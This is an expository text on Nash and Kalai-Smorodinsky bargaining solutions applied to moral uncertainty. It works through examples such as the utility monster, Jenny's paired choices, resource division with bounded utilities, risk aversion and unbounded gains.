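The utility monster shows why someone might welcome scale invariance. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a being that gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose the monster gains 1,000 if A is chosen and another person gains 1 if B is chosen. If q is the probability of A, the sum of their expected utilities is 1,000q + (1 − q), and maximising it makes A certain. The Nash solution with equal weights is a coin toss between A and B. Now suppose the monster is a moral theory with 1% credence and the other person is a theory with 99%. Maximising expected choiceworthiness on a common scale still chooses A, which scores 10 to B's 0.99, whereas the Nash solution weighted by credence gives A a probability of 1%.

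The Nash solution protects the other person whether the monster is exaggerating its gains or really does gain a thousand times more. It also gives a delegate with a trivial stake as much power as one for whom everything depends on the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider someone who likes meat only slightly better than vegetarian food, and who has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. It might well be appropriate for this person to refrain, but under the two-option result they eat meat with a probability of 60%. That probability would be the same if eating meat were only a minor wrong according to the second theory.

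Some people also object to leaving such choices to chance. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a person with 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that they should not. Their version of bargaining gives a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also offer an alternative in which the person takes the most probable action, which here means not pushing. In the meat case, the person would then eat meat for certain. This alternative removes the lottery, but it gives the less probable theory no influence on a two-option choice, however much is at stake.

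### A third option

A compromise gives the delegates something to negotiate over. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's symmetrical example, the two extreme options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the two sides, and the compromise is worth 0.7 to each. The compromise wins at any credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

To derive this range, with disagreement at (0, 0), start at (0.7, 0.7) and shift a small probability ε to the option worth (1, 0). Delegate 1 gains 0.3ε, which is 3/7 of ε as a proportion of the 0.7 it already has. Delegate 2 loses 0.7ε, which is the whole of ε as a proportion of its 0.7. The weighted Nash product multiplies these proportional changes by the credences, so the shift is an improvement only if

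p × 3/7 > 1 − p,

which means that p is above 0.7. By symmetry, a shift towards (0, 1) is an improvement only if p is below 0.3. Larger shifts don't help if a small one doesn't, because the logarithm of the product has a single peak along each edge of the frontier. Above 0.7 the solution moves gradually towards delegate 1's favourite. At a credence of 0.85, for example, it is an even lottery between the favourite and the compromise, worth (0.85, 0.35).

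The same calculation works for any compromise worth x to delegate 1 and y to delegate 2, on scales where each delegate's worst option is 0 and its best is 1. If x and y add up to more than 1, the compromise is chosen for certain when

1 − y ≤ p ≤ x.

For option C in the running example, worth (0.9, 0.4), this gives the range from 60% to 90% found earlier. At 50%, delegate 2 gets some chance of its favourite because it values C at only 0.4. If it valued C at 0.5 or more, the solution would be C for certain. A delegate therefore gets more of what it wants if the gap in value between its favourite and the compromise is large relative to the gap between the compromise and its worst option.

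A good compromise can help an improbable theory a great deal. If an option is worth 0.99 to both delegates, they choose it even when one delegate's theory has a credence of only 1%. They do so because the other delegate gives up only 1% of its possible gain, not because the improbable theory's delegate has more bargaining power.

The values of x and y have to add up to more than 1, because otherwise a lottery between the extremes is at least as good. Newberry and Ord have the intuition that an option both theories find somewhat acceptable is more appropriate than either extreme, even in some cases where it falls below the straight line between them, such as an option worth 0.45 to each theory. If lotteries are available, the Nash solution doesn't select this option, since a coin toss between the extremes is worth 0.5 to each. If lotteries are not available, it does, because the product of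 the option's values is about 0.2, compared with 0 for either extreme.

### Two choices decided together

Two separate choices can also make a compromise possible, even if each has only two options. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense moral theory. The utilitarian delegate thinks it slightly better to kill one person but cares much more about reducing extinction risk. The common-sense delegate slightly prefers to help the homeless but cares much more about not killing.

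| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

For the utilitarian delegate, the choice about killing makes a difference of 1 and the donation makes a difference of 19. For the common-sense delegate, these numbers are reversed.

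If Jenny treats the choices separately, each is between two opposed options with equal credences, so she tosses a coin for each. All four combinations have a probability of 1/4, and both delegates have an expected utility of 0. If the delegates bargain over both choices together, Jenny lets two die and funds the reduction of extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each delegate. Measured from the anti-utopia point of (−10, −10), the gains are 19 and 19, with a product of 361. The two coin tosses give gains of 10 and 10, with a product of 100.

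On scales from 0 to 1, the compromise is worth 0.95 to each delegate, so it is the solution at any credence between 5% and 95%. Each delegate in effect has a fixed amount of concern to divide between the issues. Newberry and Ord note that a theory cannot get more influence overall by treating more situations as having high stakes. If the utilitarian delegate cared equally about both issues, with a difference of 10 on each, the same combination would still be chosen at equal credences, but it would be worth 0 to the utilitarian delegate and 9 to the common-sense delegate. The utilitarian delegate would do no better than with two coin tosses, and the common-sense delegate would get the whole benefit of bargaining over both choices together.

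Even an enormous increase in a delegate's stake can leave the outcome unchanged. Suppose Jenny's credence in utilitarianism is 2%, which is too low for the compromise to be certain. The Nash solution is then to let two die and fund the reduction of extinction risk with a probability of 40%, compared with 2% if she decides the donation separately. If extinction mattered 1,000 times more to the utilitarian delegate, while its concern about killing stayed the same, the probability would still be 40%. This probability is the credence in utilitarianism divided by the share of the common-sense delegate's concern that goes to the donation (0.02 / 0.05). At this credence, the utilitarian delegate has already conceded the issue of killing entirely, so what it gets in return depends on how little the common-sense delegate minds losing the donation.

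### How many decisions belong in one bargain?

Jenny's values and options are the same in both versions, yet the verdict changes from two coin tosses to a definite plan. Decision theorists call a model that covers only a few of a person's choices a "small world" and one that covers more a "grand world". The grandest would list complete plans for the rest of the person's life. Since nobody can work with such a list, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable theory should give much the same answers across a wide variety of smaller models. The Nash solution does not, and this is one of their two main objections to it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same problem in Jenny's case, giving coin tosses when she takes the choices separately and (9, 9) when she takes them together.

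Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem if the theories share a scale and treat the issues as separable. If the numbers in the table are on a common scale, letting two die and reducing extinction risk each win by 19 to 1, whether Jenny considers the choices separately or together. But Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that versions which normalise the theories' utilities can have a small-worlds problem too. For example, rescaling each of Jenny's choices to run from 0 to 1 would produce two ties.

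Deciding separately leads to results that every delegate considers worse, such as (0, 0) instead of (9, 9). It can also lead to cycles. Newberry and Ord describe three equally probable theories that rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. If the disagreement point is the anti-utopia point, Nash bargaining over each pair gives the more popular option a probability of 2/3. If the person then takes the more probable option to avoid a lottery, they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

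Newberry and Ord agree that bargaining over everything at once would remove these problems, but they think the decision would be too complex to offer much practical guidance. They recommend convening the parliament only for choices with significant moral stakes and fairly clear options. Plant answers that planning a life is complicated even for someone who is certain about morality, so the complexity is not an objection in principle. He gives the example of a student with 40% credence in a theory that favours reducing existential risk and 60% in one that favours reducing poverty. The student has to choose a career and decide where to donate. Splitting the career 60–40 would probably bring little success in either field, but the delegates could agree on a career in one field and larger donations to the other.

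Suppose each theory regards the career and the donations as equally important. The weighted Nash solution, measured from the anti-utopia point, then gives the first theory 40% of its possible gain. A career in international development provides none of that gain, so 80% of the donations have to go to reducing existential risk. If the student considered the donations alone, 40% of them would go to reducing existential risk.

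This works well when both decisions are certain to arise. Otherwise, the delegates need to know how probable each decision is, and those probabilities can affect what the person should do today. Suppose Jenny faces the choice about killing now and will have the $1 million only with probability r. The utilitarian delegate's expected stake in the donation is 19r, compared with 1 for the choice about killing. At equal credences, it gives up the issue of killing completely only if 19r is at least 1, so r must be at least about 5%. If r is 1%, the Nash solution is to kill one person with a probability of about 40%, and to fund the reduction of extinction risk if the money arrives. Whether Jenny should kill someone would then depend on her chances of having money to give away later. This implication is hard to accept, and better planning would not remove it.

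Changes of mind are also a problem for a lifelong bargain. If Jenny lets two die today and loses most of her credence in utilitarianism tomorrow, she can either honour the bargain and give money according to credences she no longer has, or start a new one and leave the utilitarian delegate with almost nothing in return for its concession. The delegates would have reasons to influence whether she changes her mind. Plant imagines a philanthropist with credences of 40% and 60% in two theories who expects that studying moral philosophy would bring both to 50%. Each delegate is certain of its own theory, so the one that expects to lose influence has a reason to oppose the study, however much the philanthropist might learn from it.

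Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a limit they call decisionism, on which a person's options are the plans they can decide on at the time. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of a long life, but Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat them as one choice. This gives the result they want in her case and is less arbitrary than choosing a model by intuition. However, it makes the verdict depend on facts that seem morally irrelevant. If Jenny had first heard about the money a day after the choice about killing, she would have tossed a coin to decide whether to kill someone. Two people with the same values, facing the same choices, could also get different verdicts because one is better at planning.

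Including more decisions in the bargain doesn't help if only one decision is left. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* raised the case of an important decision on one's deathbed, where one theory regards option A as vastly worse than B and a slightly more probable theory regards A as a tiny bit better. The bargain then covers only these two options, and Nash bargaining from the anti-utopia point gives A a probability of slightly more than half.

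Other participants suggested having the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will arise, or adding dummy decisions that will never be carried out. The delegate that barely cares could then give way on the real decision in return for winning an imaginary one. This might produce the right choice in the deathbed case, but that delegate would get nothing real for its concession. The result would also depend on which imaginary decisions were included, and neither theory determines which ones to include.

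## How are resources divided when one delegate can be satisfied and another cannot?

How delegates divide a resource depends on how each one's utility rises with the amount it receives. Suppose two delegates with equal weights divide a stock of R units, and neither receives anything unless they agree. Delegate 1's utility from x units is x, which has no upper limit. Delegate 2's utility from y units is 1 − e^(−y), where e is about 2.718. One unit gives delegate 2 a utility of 0.63, two units give 0.86 and three give 0.95, but no amount gives it more than 1.

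Delegate 1 might represent a total utilitarian theory on which each unit of resources creates the same number of additional happy lives. Delegate 2 might represent a theory that aims only to protect a particular population from a disease, and the first few units reach most of those people. Each delegate cares only about the resources it receives. Neither prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average amount for certain, so lotteries offer no improvement and both solutions are fixed divisions of the stock.

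The Nash solution maximises (R − y)(1 − exp(−y)). At the maximum, the slope of this product is zero:

(R − y)exp(−y) − (1 − exp(−y)) = 0.

Multiplying by exp(y) and rearranging gives

exp(y) + y = R + 1.

For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, delegate 1's greatest possible gain is R and delegate 2's is 1 − exp(−R), which is almost exactly 1 when R is 10 or more. Equal fractions then require 1 − y/R = 1 − exp(−y), or

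y·exp(y) = R.

The table gives delegate 2's holding and utility. Delegate 1 gets the rest of the stock. (For R = 1, the Kalai-Smorodinsky figures use the exact value of delegate 2's greatest gain.)

| Stock R | Nash: units | Nash: utility | Kalai-Smorodinsky: units | Kalai-Smorodinsky: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.89 | 1.75 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.99 | 3.39 | 0.97 |
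| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.999 | 5.25 | 0.995 |

When resources are scarce, the two delegates get similar amounts. As the stock grows, delegate 2's holding grows only logarithmically. If the stock rises from 100 units to 1,000, the Nash solution gives delegate 2 about 2.3 of the additional 900 units.

Delegate 2 does better under the Nash solution than under Kalai-Smorodinsky when the stock is large. With 100 units, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each delegate 96.6% of its greatest possible gain. Moving a tenth of a unit from delegate 1 to delegate 2 would then raise delegate 2's gain by about 0.3% and lower delegate 1's by about 0.1%, which increases the product of their gains that the Nash solution maximizes.

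Scale invariance ensures only that multiplying delegate 2's utility by a constant, such as 10, doesn't change the division. The division does change if delegate 2 needs ten times as many units to reach any given level of utility, so that its utility is 1 − exp(−y/10). Dividing 100 units is then like dividing 10 units in the original example, and the Nash solution gives delegate 2 about 21.8 units instead of 4.57. A delegate therefore gets more if it is harder to satisfy, which gives it a reason to exaggerate how much it needs.

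### Elasticity and shares

The **elasticity** of a delegate's gain in its own resources is, for small changes, the percentage by which the gain rises when the delegate's holding rises by 1%. If g(x) is the gain from x units and g′(x) is its slope, the elasticity is

e = x·g′(x) / g(x).

A linear gain has an elasticity of 1. A gain equal to the square root of x has an elasticity of 1/2, because 1% more resources raises the square root by about 0.5%. Delegate 2's elasticity is y / (exp(y) − 1), which is 0.58 at one unit and 0.16 at three.

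Under the weighted Nash solution, each delegate's share of the stock is proportional to its credence weight times its elasticity. To derive this, write wᵢ for delegate i's weight and xᵢ for its holding. The solution maximises the sum of wᵢ log gᵢ(xᵢ), with the holdings adding up to R. At the best division, moving a tiny amount from one delegate to another cannot raise the sum, so the slope wᵢgᵢ′(xᵢ) / gᵢ(xᵢ) must be the same for every delegate. Call this common value λ. Multiplying by xᵢ gives wᵢeᵢ = λxᵢ, and dividing each holding by the total gives

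xᵢ / R = wᵢeᵢ / (w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ).

The rule holds if gains change smoothly and returns never increase. Because a delegate's elasticity may depend on how much it holds, the rule usually gives a condition the solution must satisfy instead of a direct formula. With 10 units, for example, delegate 2's elasticity at the Nash solution is 0.278, and its share of the stock is 0.278/1.278, or 21.8%.

*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) uses the same quantity to compare two people who might bargain against the same opponent. The second person would obtain more than the first if, at the division the first would reach, the second's elasticity is higher than the first's.

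If every gain is linear, all the elasticities are 1 and each theory's share equals its credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of James, who divides a charitable budget between reducing poverty and improving animal welfare. Each of his two theories values a different cause far above the other, and neither cause has diminishing returns. If James has 70% credence in the theory that favours reducing poverty, 70% of the money goes to reducing poverty. This result assumes that gains are measured from the anti-utopia point.

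A delegate's elasticity depends on the available opportunities as well as its moral theory. A total utilitarian delegate may place no limit on the value of saving lives and yet have few good ways to spend money. After the cheapest opportunities run out, each additional dollar saves fewer lives, and the delegate's elasticity falls even though its moral theory has not changed.

### Curvature and limits

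To test whether delegate 1 gets more because its utility has no limit, we can vary delegate 2's utility while keeping delegate 1's linear and the stock fixed at 100 units.

| Delegate 2's utility | Upper limit | Units under Nash | Units under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | None | 50 | 50 |
| √y | None | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| log(1 + y) | None | 23.1 | 27.5 |
| y up to 50 units, then constant | 50 | 50 | 33.3 |
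| 1 − exp(−y) | 1 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Delegate 2's square-root utility has no upper limit, but its elasticity is 1/2 while delegate 1's is 1, so the Nash solution gives delegate 1 two-thirds of the stock and delegate 2 one-third, the same split as in Kıbrıs's tariff example. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each delegate the same fraction of their maximum utility. If s is delegate 2's share, this requires 1 − s = √s, so delegate 2 gets about 0.38 of the stock and delegate 1 gets about 0.62. Under both solutions, the shares don't depend on the size of the stock.

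The logarithm also has no upper limit, but its elasticity keeps falling. With a stock of one million units, the Nash solution gives the logarithmic delegate only about 8%. If the stock is 100 units, a delegate that values its first 50 units equally and wants nothing more gets all 50 under Nash, the same amount an insatiable linear delegate would get. Its utility is bounded, but its returns don't diminish before it reaches the limit. The Nash division therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish over the amounts a delegate might receive. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the delegate with the 50-unit limit only a third of the stock, because its greatest possible gain is 50 instead of 100 and each unit is therefore a larger fraction of that gain.

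A delegate with increasing returns does not necessarily get more than a linear one. Suppose delegate 1's utility is x² and delegate 2's is y. The elasticity rule would give delegate 1 two thirds of the stock, with a Nash product of 4R³/27. But a coin toss for the whole stock gives expected gains of R²/2 and R/2, with a larger product of R³/4. The Nash solution is therefore the coin toss, which gives each delegate half the stock on average. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, similarly observe that when two people who both enjoy risk bargain over a dollar, each gets the whole dollar with probability 1/2, however much they enjoy risk.

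### Risk aversion

The curvature of a utility function also reflects aversion to risk, as in Kıbrıs's tariff example. Delegate 2 would accept a guaranteed 0.69 units in place of an even chance of 10 units or nothing, whereas delegate 1 would require 5. The division of the stock therefore illustrates the well-known result that a more risk-averse bargainer gets less.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a party does better when its opponent is replaced by one more averse to every gamble. In Rausser and Simon's restatement, two parties divide a fixed stock, each benefits only from its own share, and disagreement leaves both with nothing.

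The elasticity rule shows why this holds for Nash. A more risk-averse delegate has a gain of φ(g) instead of g, where φ is increasing, starts at 0 and becomes less steep as g rises. The new elasticity is the old one multiplied by g·φ′(g)/φ(g), which is less than 1 because the slope of φ at any point is less than its average slope up to that point. For Kalai-Smorodinsky, if both versions of the delegate's utility are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the more risk-averse version is higher at every holding in between, so the delegate needs fewer units to reach any given fraction of its greatest gain.

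In *Fear of Ruin* (2005), Foncel and Treich describe the same effect with a measure that Aumann and Kurz introduced in 1977. A party's fear of ruin is u/u′, its gain divided by the rate at which that gain rises with resources. Multiplying this by a small probability of losing everything gives approximately the amount the party would give up to remove that risk. With equal weights, the Nash solution equalises the parties' fear of ruin. In the example with 10 units, it is 7.82 for both delegates, so either would give up about 0.08 units to avoid a 1% risk of losing its holding. That is 1% of delegate 1's holding and nearly 4% of delegate 2's.

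Intuitively, each party could hold out for slightly more at the risk of losing everything it has won so far, and the party that fears this loss more gives way sooner. Burgos, Grant and Kajii reach a related result from a game in which the parties take turns making offers and talks may break down by chance. If the parties' preferences are smooth, then as the risk of breakdown approaches zero, they become equally willing to risk disagreement for a small improvement.

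This explanation is less convincing for moral theories, whose delegates are imaginary and cannot lose anything through a breakdown. Volij and Winter argue that even when the bargainers are real people, it is odd for attitudes to risk to affect a final division that involves no risk. Roth's explanation relies on each party's uncertainty about what the other will do, but Nash's model does not include the probability of a breakdown.

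They also show that the result depends on expected utility theory. Under an alternative theory by Menahem Yaari, utility is linear in money, and attitudes to risk appear in how people weigh probabilities. If both parties are risk-averse in Yaari's sense, the degree of their aversion does not affect the Nash division. If both are risk-seeking, a party that becomes more so gets less, which is the opposite of what the usual result might suggest. However, Yaari's theory can't represent delegate 2, because a delegate with linear utility values each additional unit as much as the last.

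For moral theories, it seems better to defend the effect of curvature by saying that a delegate gets fewer units because more would do little good by its own standards. But the curvature of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities can reflect either diminishing value or caution about gambles. Two theories could agree that every unit saves ten lives, while one is much more averse to risking those lives. The cautious theory would get less money, even if James's decision involved no risk. This is harder to justify than giving less to a theory whose projects have run out.

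The result also has exceptions within expected utility theory. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that risk aversion can help a party when an agreement might leave it worse off than disagreement. Suppose the only possible agreements are lotteries between A, which is best for delegate 2 and worst for delegate 1, and B, which is the reverse. Without agreement, the outcome is D, which each delegate values at 0.2 on a scale from its worst option to its best. The Nash solution is an even lottery. If delegate 2 becomes more averse to risk, it values the certainty of D more highly, say at 0.4, and the solution gives A a probability of 60%, because delegate 2 needs better terms in return for taking the risk.

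Rausser and Simon show that the result is fragile even without risky agreements. A party can be more averse to every gamble except those that might leave it with almost nothing, and still get more than a less risk-averse party would. Their proof assumes diminishing returns throughout, but a minimum need produces the same effect more simply. Suppose delegate 2 gains nothing from its first 2 units, and its utility from larger amounts is 1 − exp(−1.5(y − 2)). It is now more averse to any gamble that is certain to leave it with at least 2 units, but with a stock of 10, its holding under the Nash solution still rises from 2.18 to about 3.58. A theory that recommends a project with high start-up costs could benefit in this way.

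Other exceptions depend on how the parties negotiate. In a model where each side tries to outlast the other without knowing the other's preferences, Osborne finds that when one party becomes more risk-averse, its opponent may lose. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* reports that risk aversion may increase a party's payoff even with full information, when the parties alternate offers and prefer to settle sooner. These results matter more for negotiations between people than for moral theories, whose delegates follow no particular procedure unless we stipulate one.

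### Comparing resources and satisfaction

When 100 units are divided, the Nash solution gives delegate 1 more than 95% of the resources, while delegate 2 reaches about 99% of its greatest possible utility. One could say that delegate 1 has won because it controls nearly all the resources, or that delegate 2 has done at least as well because it has nearly all it wants.

Unequal credences make the first reading more troubling. Suppose someone has 99% credence in delegate 2's theory and 1% in delegate 1's. The weighted Nash solution gives delegate 2 about 9.1 units and delegate 1 about 90.9, so most of the budget goes to a theory the person considers almost certainly false. Kaczmarek and colleagues find it attractive to divide resources in proportion to credence, which would give 99 units to delegate 2 and 1 to delegate 1.

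There is a good reply in defense of the satisfaction reading. Delegate 2's utility from 9.1 units is already about 0.9999. Giving it the other 89.9 units would add only about 0.0001, while reducing delegate 1's utility from 90.9 to 1. If resources matter only for what they achieve, someone who is nearly certain of delegate 2's theory gives up very little by that theory's standards. Delegate 1 also gets no bonus for being insatiable, since it would get only half the stock against another linear delegate with equal weight.

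However, a small fraction of a delegate's greatest possible gain may still be important. Suppose the goal of delegate 2's theory is to protect a million people from a fatal disease, and its utility is the proportion protected. At equal credences, its 4.57 units leave about 10,000 people unprotected. One more unit would protect about 6,500 of them and reduce delegate 1's gain by about 1%. The Nash solution leaves that unit with delegate 1 because it would raise delegate 2's gain by only about 0.7%. The allocation would be the same if the unit could protect 6.5 million people out of a billion. Anyone who can compare those lives with what delegate 1 would do with the unit may reasonably object.

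The satisfaction reading also works less well when returns diminish without levelling off. If delegate 2's utility is √y, the Nash solution gives it a third of the stock and 58% of its greatest possible utility. The other delegate, whose utility is linear, gets two thirds of the stock and 67% of its greatest possible utility, so delegate 2 is behind on both measures. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both delegates about 62% of their greatest possible utility, though delegate 2 still gets fewer resources.

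On balance, the satisfaction reading is more convincing when delegate 2 is close to its limit and the remaining shortfall is unimportant. Someone who still wants credence to determine control over resources can start the bargaining from shares proportional to credence, and then neither delegate would give up any of its units.

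## What happens when a delegate's possible gains have no upper limit?

When delegates divide a finite stock, the stock limits how much even an insatiable delegate can gain. The easiest way to see what happens without a limit is to start with one and raise it. Suppose two delegates with equal weights have three options: A, worth (0, 1); a compromise, worth (9, 0.9); and B, worth (M, 0). The disagreement point is (0, 0), so M is delegate 1's greatest possible gain.

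### Raising the limit

The table gives both delegates' expected utilities as M rises.

| M | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (9, 0.90) | (9, 0.90) |
| 12 | (9, 0.90) | (9.4, 0.78) |
| 18 | (9, 0.90) | (11.6, 0.64) |
| 50 | (25, 0.55) | (26.2, 0.52) |
| 90 | (45, 0.50) | (45, 0.50) |
| 1,000 | (500, 0.50) | (500, 0.50) |

Delegate 2's utility falls from 0.9 to 0.5, although no option has become worse for it. Scale invariance does not prevent this, because only B has become better for delegate 1. Dividing all of delegate 1's utilities by M gives B a utility of 1 and the compromise a utility of 9/M. Raising M therefore has the same effect as making the compromise worse for delegate 1.

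The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes as soon as M passes 10. Under the compromise, delegate 2 gets 90% of its greatest possible gain, and at M = 10 so does delegate 1. At M = 12 the compromise gives delegate 1 only 75%, so the solution has to include about a 13% chance of B to make the fractions equal again. Between M = 10 and M = 90, delegate 2's utility is 0.9M / (1.9M − 9).

The Nash solution selects the compromise with certainty until M passes 18. By the condition derived earlier for a third option, this happens at equal weights as long as the compromise gives each delegate at least half of its greatest possible gain. At M = 18, the compromise's gain of 9 is exactly half. For M between 18 and 90, delegate 2's utility is 0.45M / (M − 9).

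When M is above 90, the compromise is no longer on the frontier. A lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B gives delegate 2 the same 0.9 as the compromise, but it gives delegate 1 a tenth of M, which is more than the compromise's 9. The frontier is a straight line from A to B, and both solutions are equivalent to a coin toss between the two outcomes.

In between, the choice of solution matters a good deal. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) measures how far apart the two solutions can be when both delegates' utilities run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at the ideal point. The greatest distance is √5/6 (about 0.37), which occurs when the compromise is worth (0.5, 1). The example comes close to this at M = 18, where the compromise is worth (0.5, 0.9) on those scales and the solutions are about 0.29 apart.

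The two solutions agree above 90 because the feasible set is then a triangle. Rachmilevitch notes that on a triangle, every efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant solution gives each delegate half of its greatest possible gain. Someone who thinks 0.5 is too little for delegate 2 would have to give up one of those three axioms, change the weights or change the disagreement point.

### A floor for each delegate

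Delegate 2's utility stops falling at 0.5 because the weighted Nash solution guarantees each delegate at least its credence weight times its greatest possible gain. This holds for any number of delegates, as long as the feasible set is convex and the solution exists.

1. Let wᵢ be delegate i's weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and let gᵢ* be its gain at the Nash solution. Take any other feasible point where nobody falls below disagreement, and call the gains there gᵢ.
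2. Because the set is convex, the delegates can give the other point a small probability ε and the Nash solution the rest. This changes delegate i's gain by a proportion of ε(gᵢ/gᵢ* − 1).
3. The Nash solution maximises the weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, so the weighted sum of these proportional changes cannot be positive. Therefore w₁g₁/g₁* + … + wₙgₙ/gₙ* ≤ 1.
4. Now let the other point be the one where delegate 1 gets its greatest possible gain, G₁. The other delegates' terms are zero or more, so w₁G₁/g₁* ≤ 1, which means that g₁* is at least w₁G₁. The same argument applies to every delegate.

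With two delegates, the inequality in step 3 means that the whole feasible set lies on one side of a straight line through the Nash solution. When the solution is (9, 0.9), this line meets delegate 1's axis at 18. B can therefore improve for delegate 1 without changing the solution until M reaches 18, the threshold found above.

de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, attributes the underlying result about lines to John Harsanyi and uses it to derive a floor for any number of players with equal weights. Joel Sobel had proposed the equal-weights floor as an axiom in 1981, under the name "midpoint domination". Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, extended it to unequal weights for two players and proved that the weighted Nash solution is the only one that satisfies both this floor and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Rachmilevitch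 (2016), in *Weighted randomized dictatorship and the asymmetric Nash solution*, gives another characterisation based on a similar axiom.

Anbarci and Sun's proof encloses the feasible set in a triangle, like the earlier proof of Nash's theorem. In the triangle, the floors together give exactly the Nash point, so any solution that respects them must choose it. Independence then requires the same choice in the original feasible set. Neither the floor nor independence assumes scale invariance, but the only solution that satisfies both is scale invariant, so someone who accepts both axioms cannot consistently reject scale invariance.

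The floor is a share of a delegate's greatest possible gain, and it can be lower than what the delegate would get at the random-dictator point. de Clippel gives an example in which the options are worth (1, 1) and (2, 0), with disagreement at (0, 0). Delegate 1 would choose the second option and delegate 2 the first, so a random dictator would give them 1.5 and 0.5 on average. The Nash solution is (1, 1), which gives delegate 1 half of its greatest possible gain of 2. Delegate 1 would average more under a random dictator because it still gets 1 when delegate 2 chooses.

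The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also guarantees each of n delegates at least 1/n of its greatest possible gain. A lottery that picks each delegate's best point with probability 1/n gives every delegate at least this much. With two delegates, the solution is efficient and gives both the same fraction of their greatest possible gains, so that fraction must be at least 1/2, or the lottery would be better for both. With more delegates, the lexicographic version makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, so every delegate gets at least 1/n.

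Under the weighted Nash solution, delegate 2's floor depends on the credences of the person in the example. If the person has 10% credence in delegate 1's theory, delegate 2's floor is 0.9, which is what the compromise already gives it, so raising M from 10 to any finite number does not reduce its utility. At 30% credence, the Nash solution is no longer the compromise once M exceeds 30, and delegate 2's utility falls to 0.7 by the time M reaches 90.

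The Nash solution is much less vulnerable to an improbable theory with enormous stakes than maximising expected choiceworthiness is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any one time. Her credence in insect sentience is small, but not small enough to offset that number, so she decides to devote nearly all her time and money to reducing insect suffering. If her credence is one in a million, the weighted Nash solution guarantees the view that insects are not sentient at least 99.9999% of its greatest possible gain, however many insects there are.

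Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this behaviour "fanaticism", though they are not certain it is a mistake. The guarantee also covers only gains over the disagreement point, so it does little for a theory for which that point is already terrible.

### Removing the limit

Now let the options include one worth (n, 0) for every whole number n, as well as A and the compromise. Each option still has a finite value, but the values have no upper limit. Consider a lottery that gives option n with probability 1/√n and A otherwise. Its expected utilities are

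(√n, 1 − 1/√n),

and the product of the gains is √n − 1. With n = 10,000 the delegates get (100, 0.99), and with n = 1,000,000 they get (1,000, 0.999). The product grows without end, so no lottery maximises it and the Nash solution does not exist.

The floor also implies that none of these lotteries is a Nash solution. A Nash solution would have to give delegate 1 at least half of its greatest possible gain, which is now infinite, but each lottery gives delegate 1 only a finite amount.

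The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not exist either, because delegate 1's coordinate of the ideal point is infinite. If any finite gain counted as a zero fraction of infinity, equal fractions would leave delegate 2 with nothing and delegate 1 with only a finite gain. The delegates could give delegate 1 the same gain and still leave delegate 2 with almost all of its maximum gain.

Switching to another efficient solution does not help much. For any lottery in which delegate 2 gets less than 1, some other lottery is better for both delegates. It gives delegate 1 a tiny chance of a payoff large enough to leave it better off, and it puts the remaining probability on A, so delegate 2 also gets more. The only efficient agreement is therefore A for certain, which gives nothing to delegate 1, the delegate whose possible gains are unlimited.

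This breakdown happens when delegate 1's payoff keeps growing while delegate 2's loss stays limited. It does not happen if option n is worth (n, 1 − n) and delegate 2's utility has no lower limit, even though delegate 1's payoffs have no upper limit. Every lottery over these options and A then gives utilities that add up to 1, so neither delegate can gain more than 1 without pushing the other below disagreement.

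### Why the capped bargains do not settle the matter

A natural approach is to put an upper limit on the delegate's possible gains, solve the problem, and see what the solution approaches as the limit rises. With equal weights, delegate 2 gets exactly 0.5 under every limit of 90 or more, so 0.5 looks like the answer for the unlimited problem too.

But suppose we hold delegate 1's expected gain fixed and raise the limit. To give delegate 1 an expected gain of one million, the delegates can choose an option worth one billion to delegate 1 with a probability of 0.001, and A otherwise. Delegate 2 then gets 0.999. In general, if delegate 1's expected gain is K and the limit M is large, delegate 2 can get 1 − K/M, which approaches 1 as M rises. So however large delegate 1's fixed gain is, delegate 2 can still get 0.999 if the limit is high enough.

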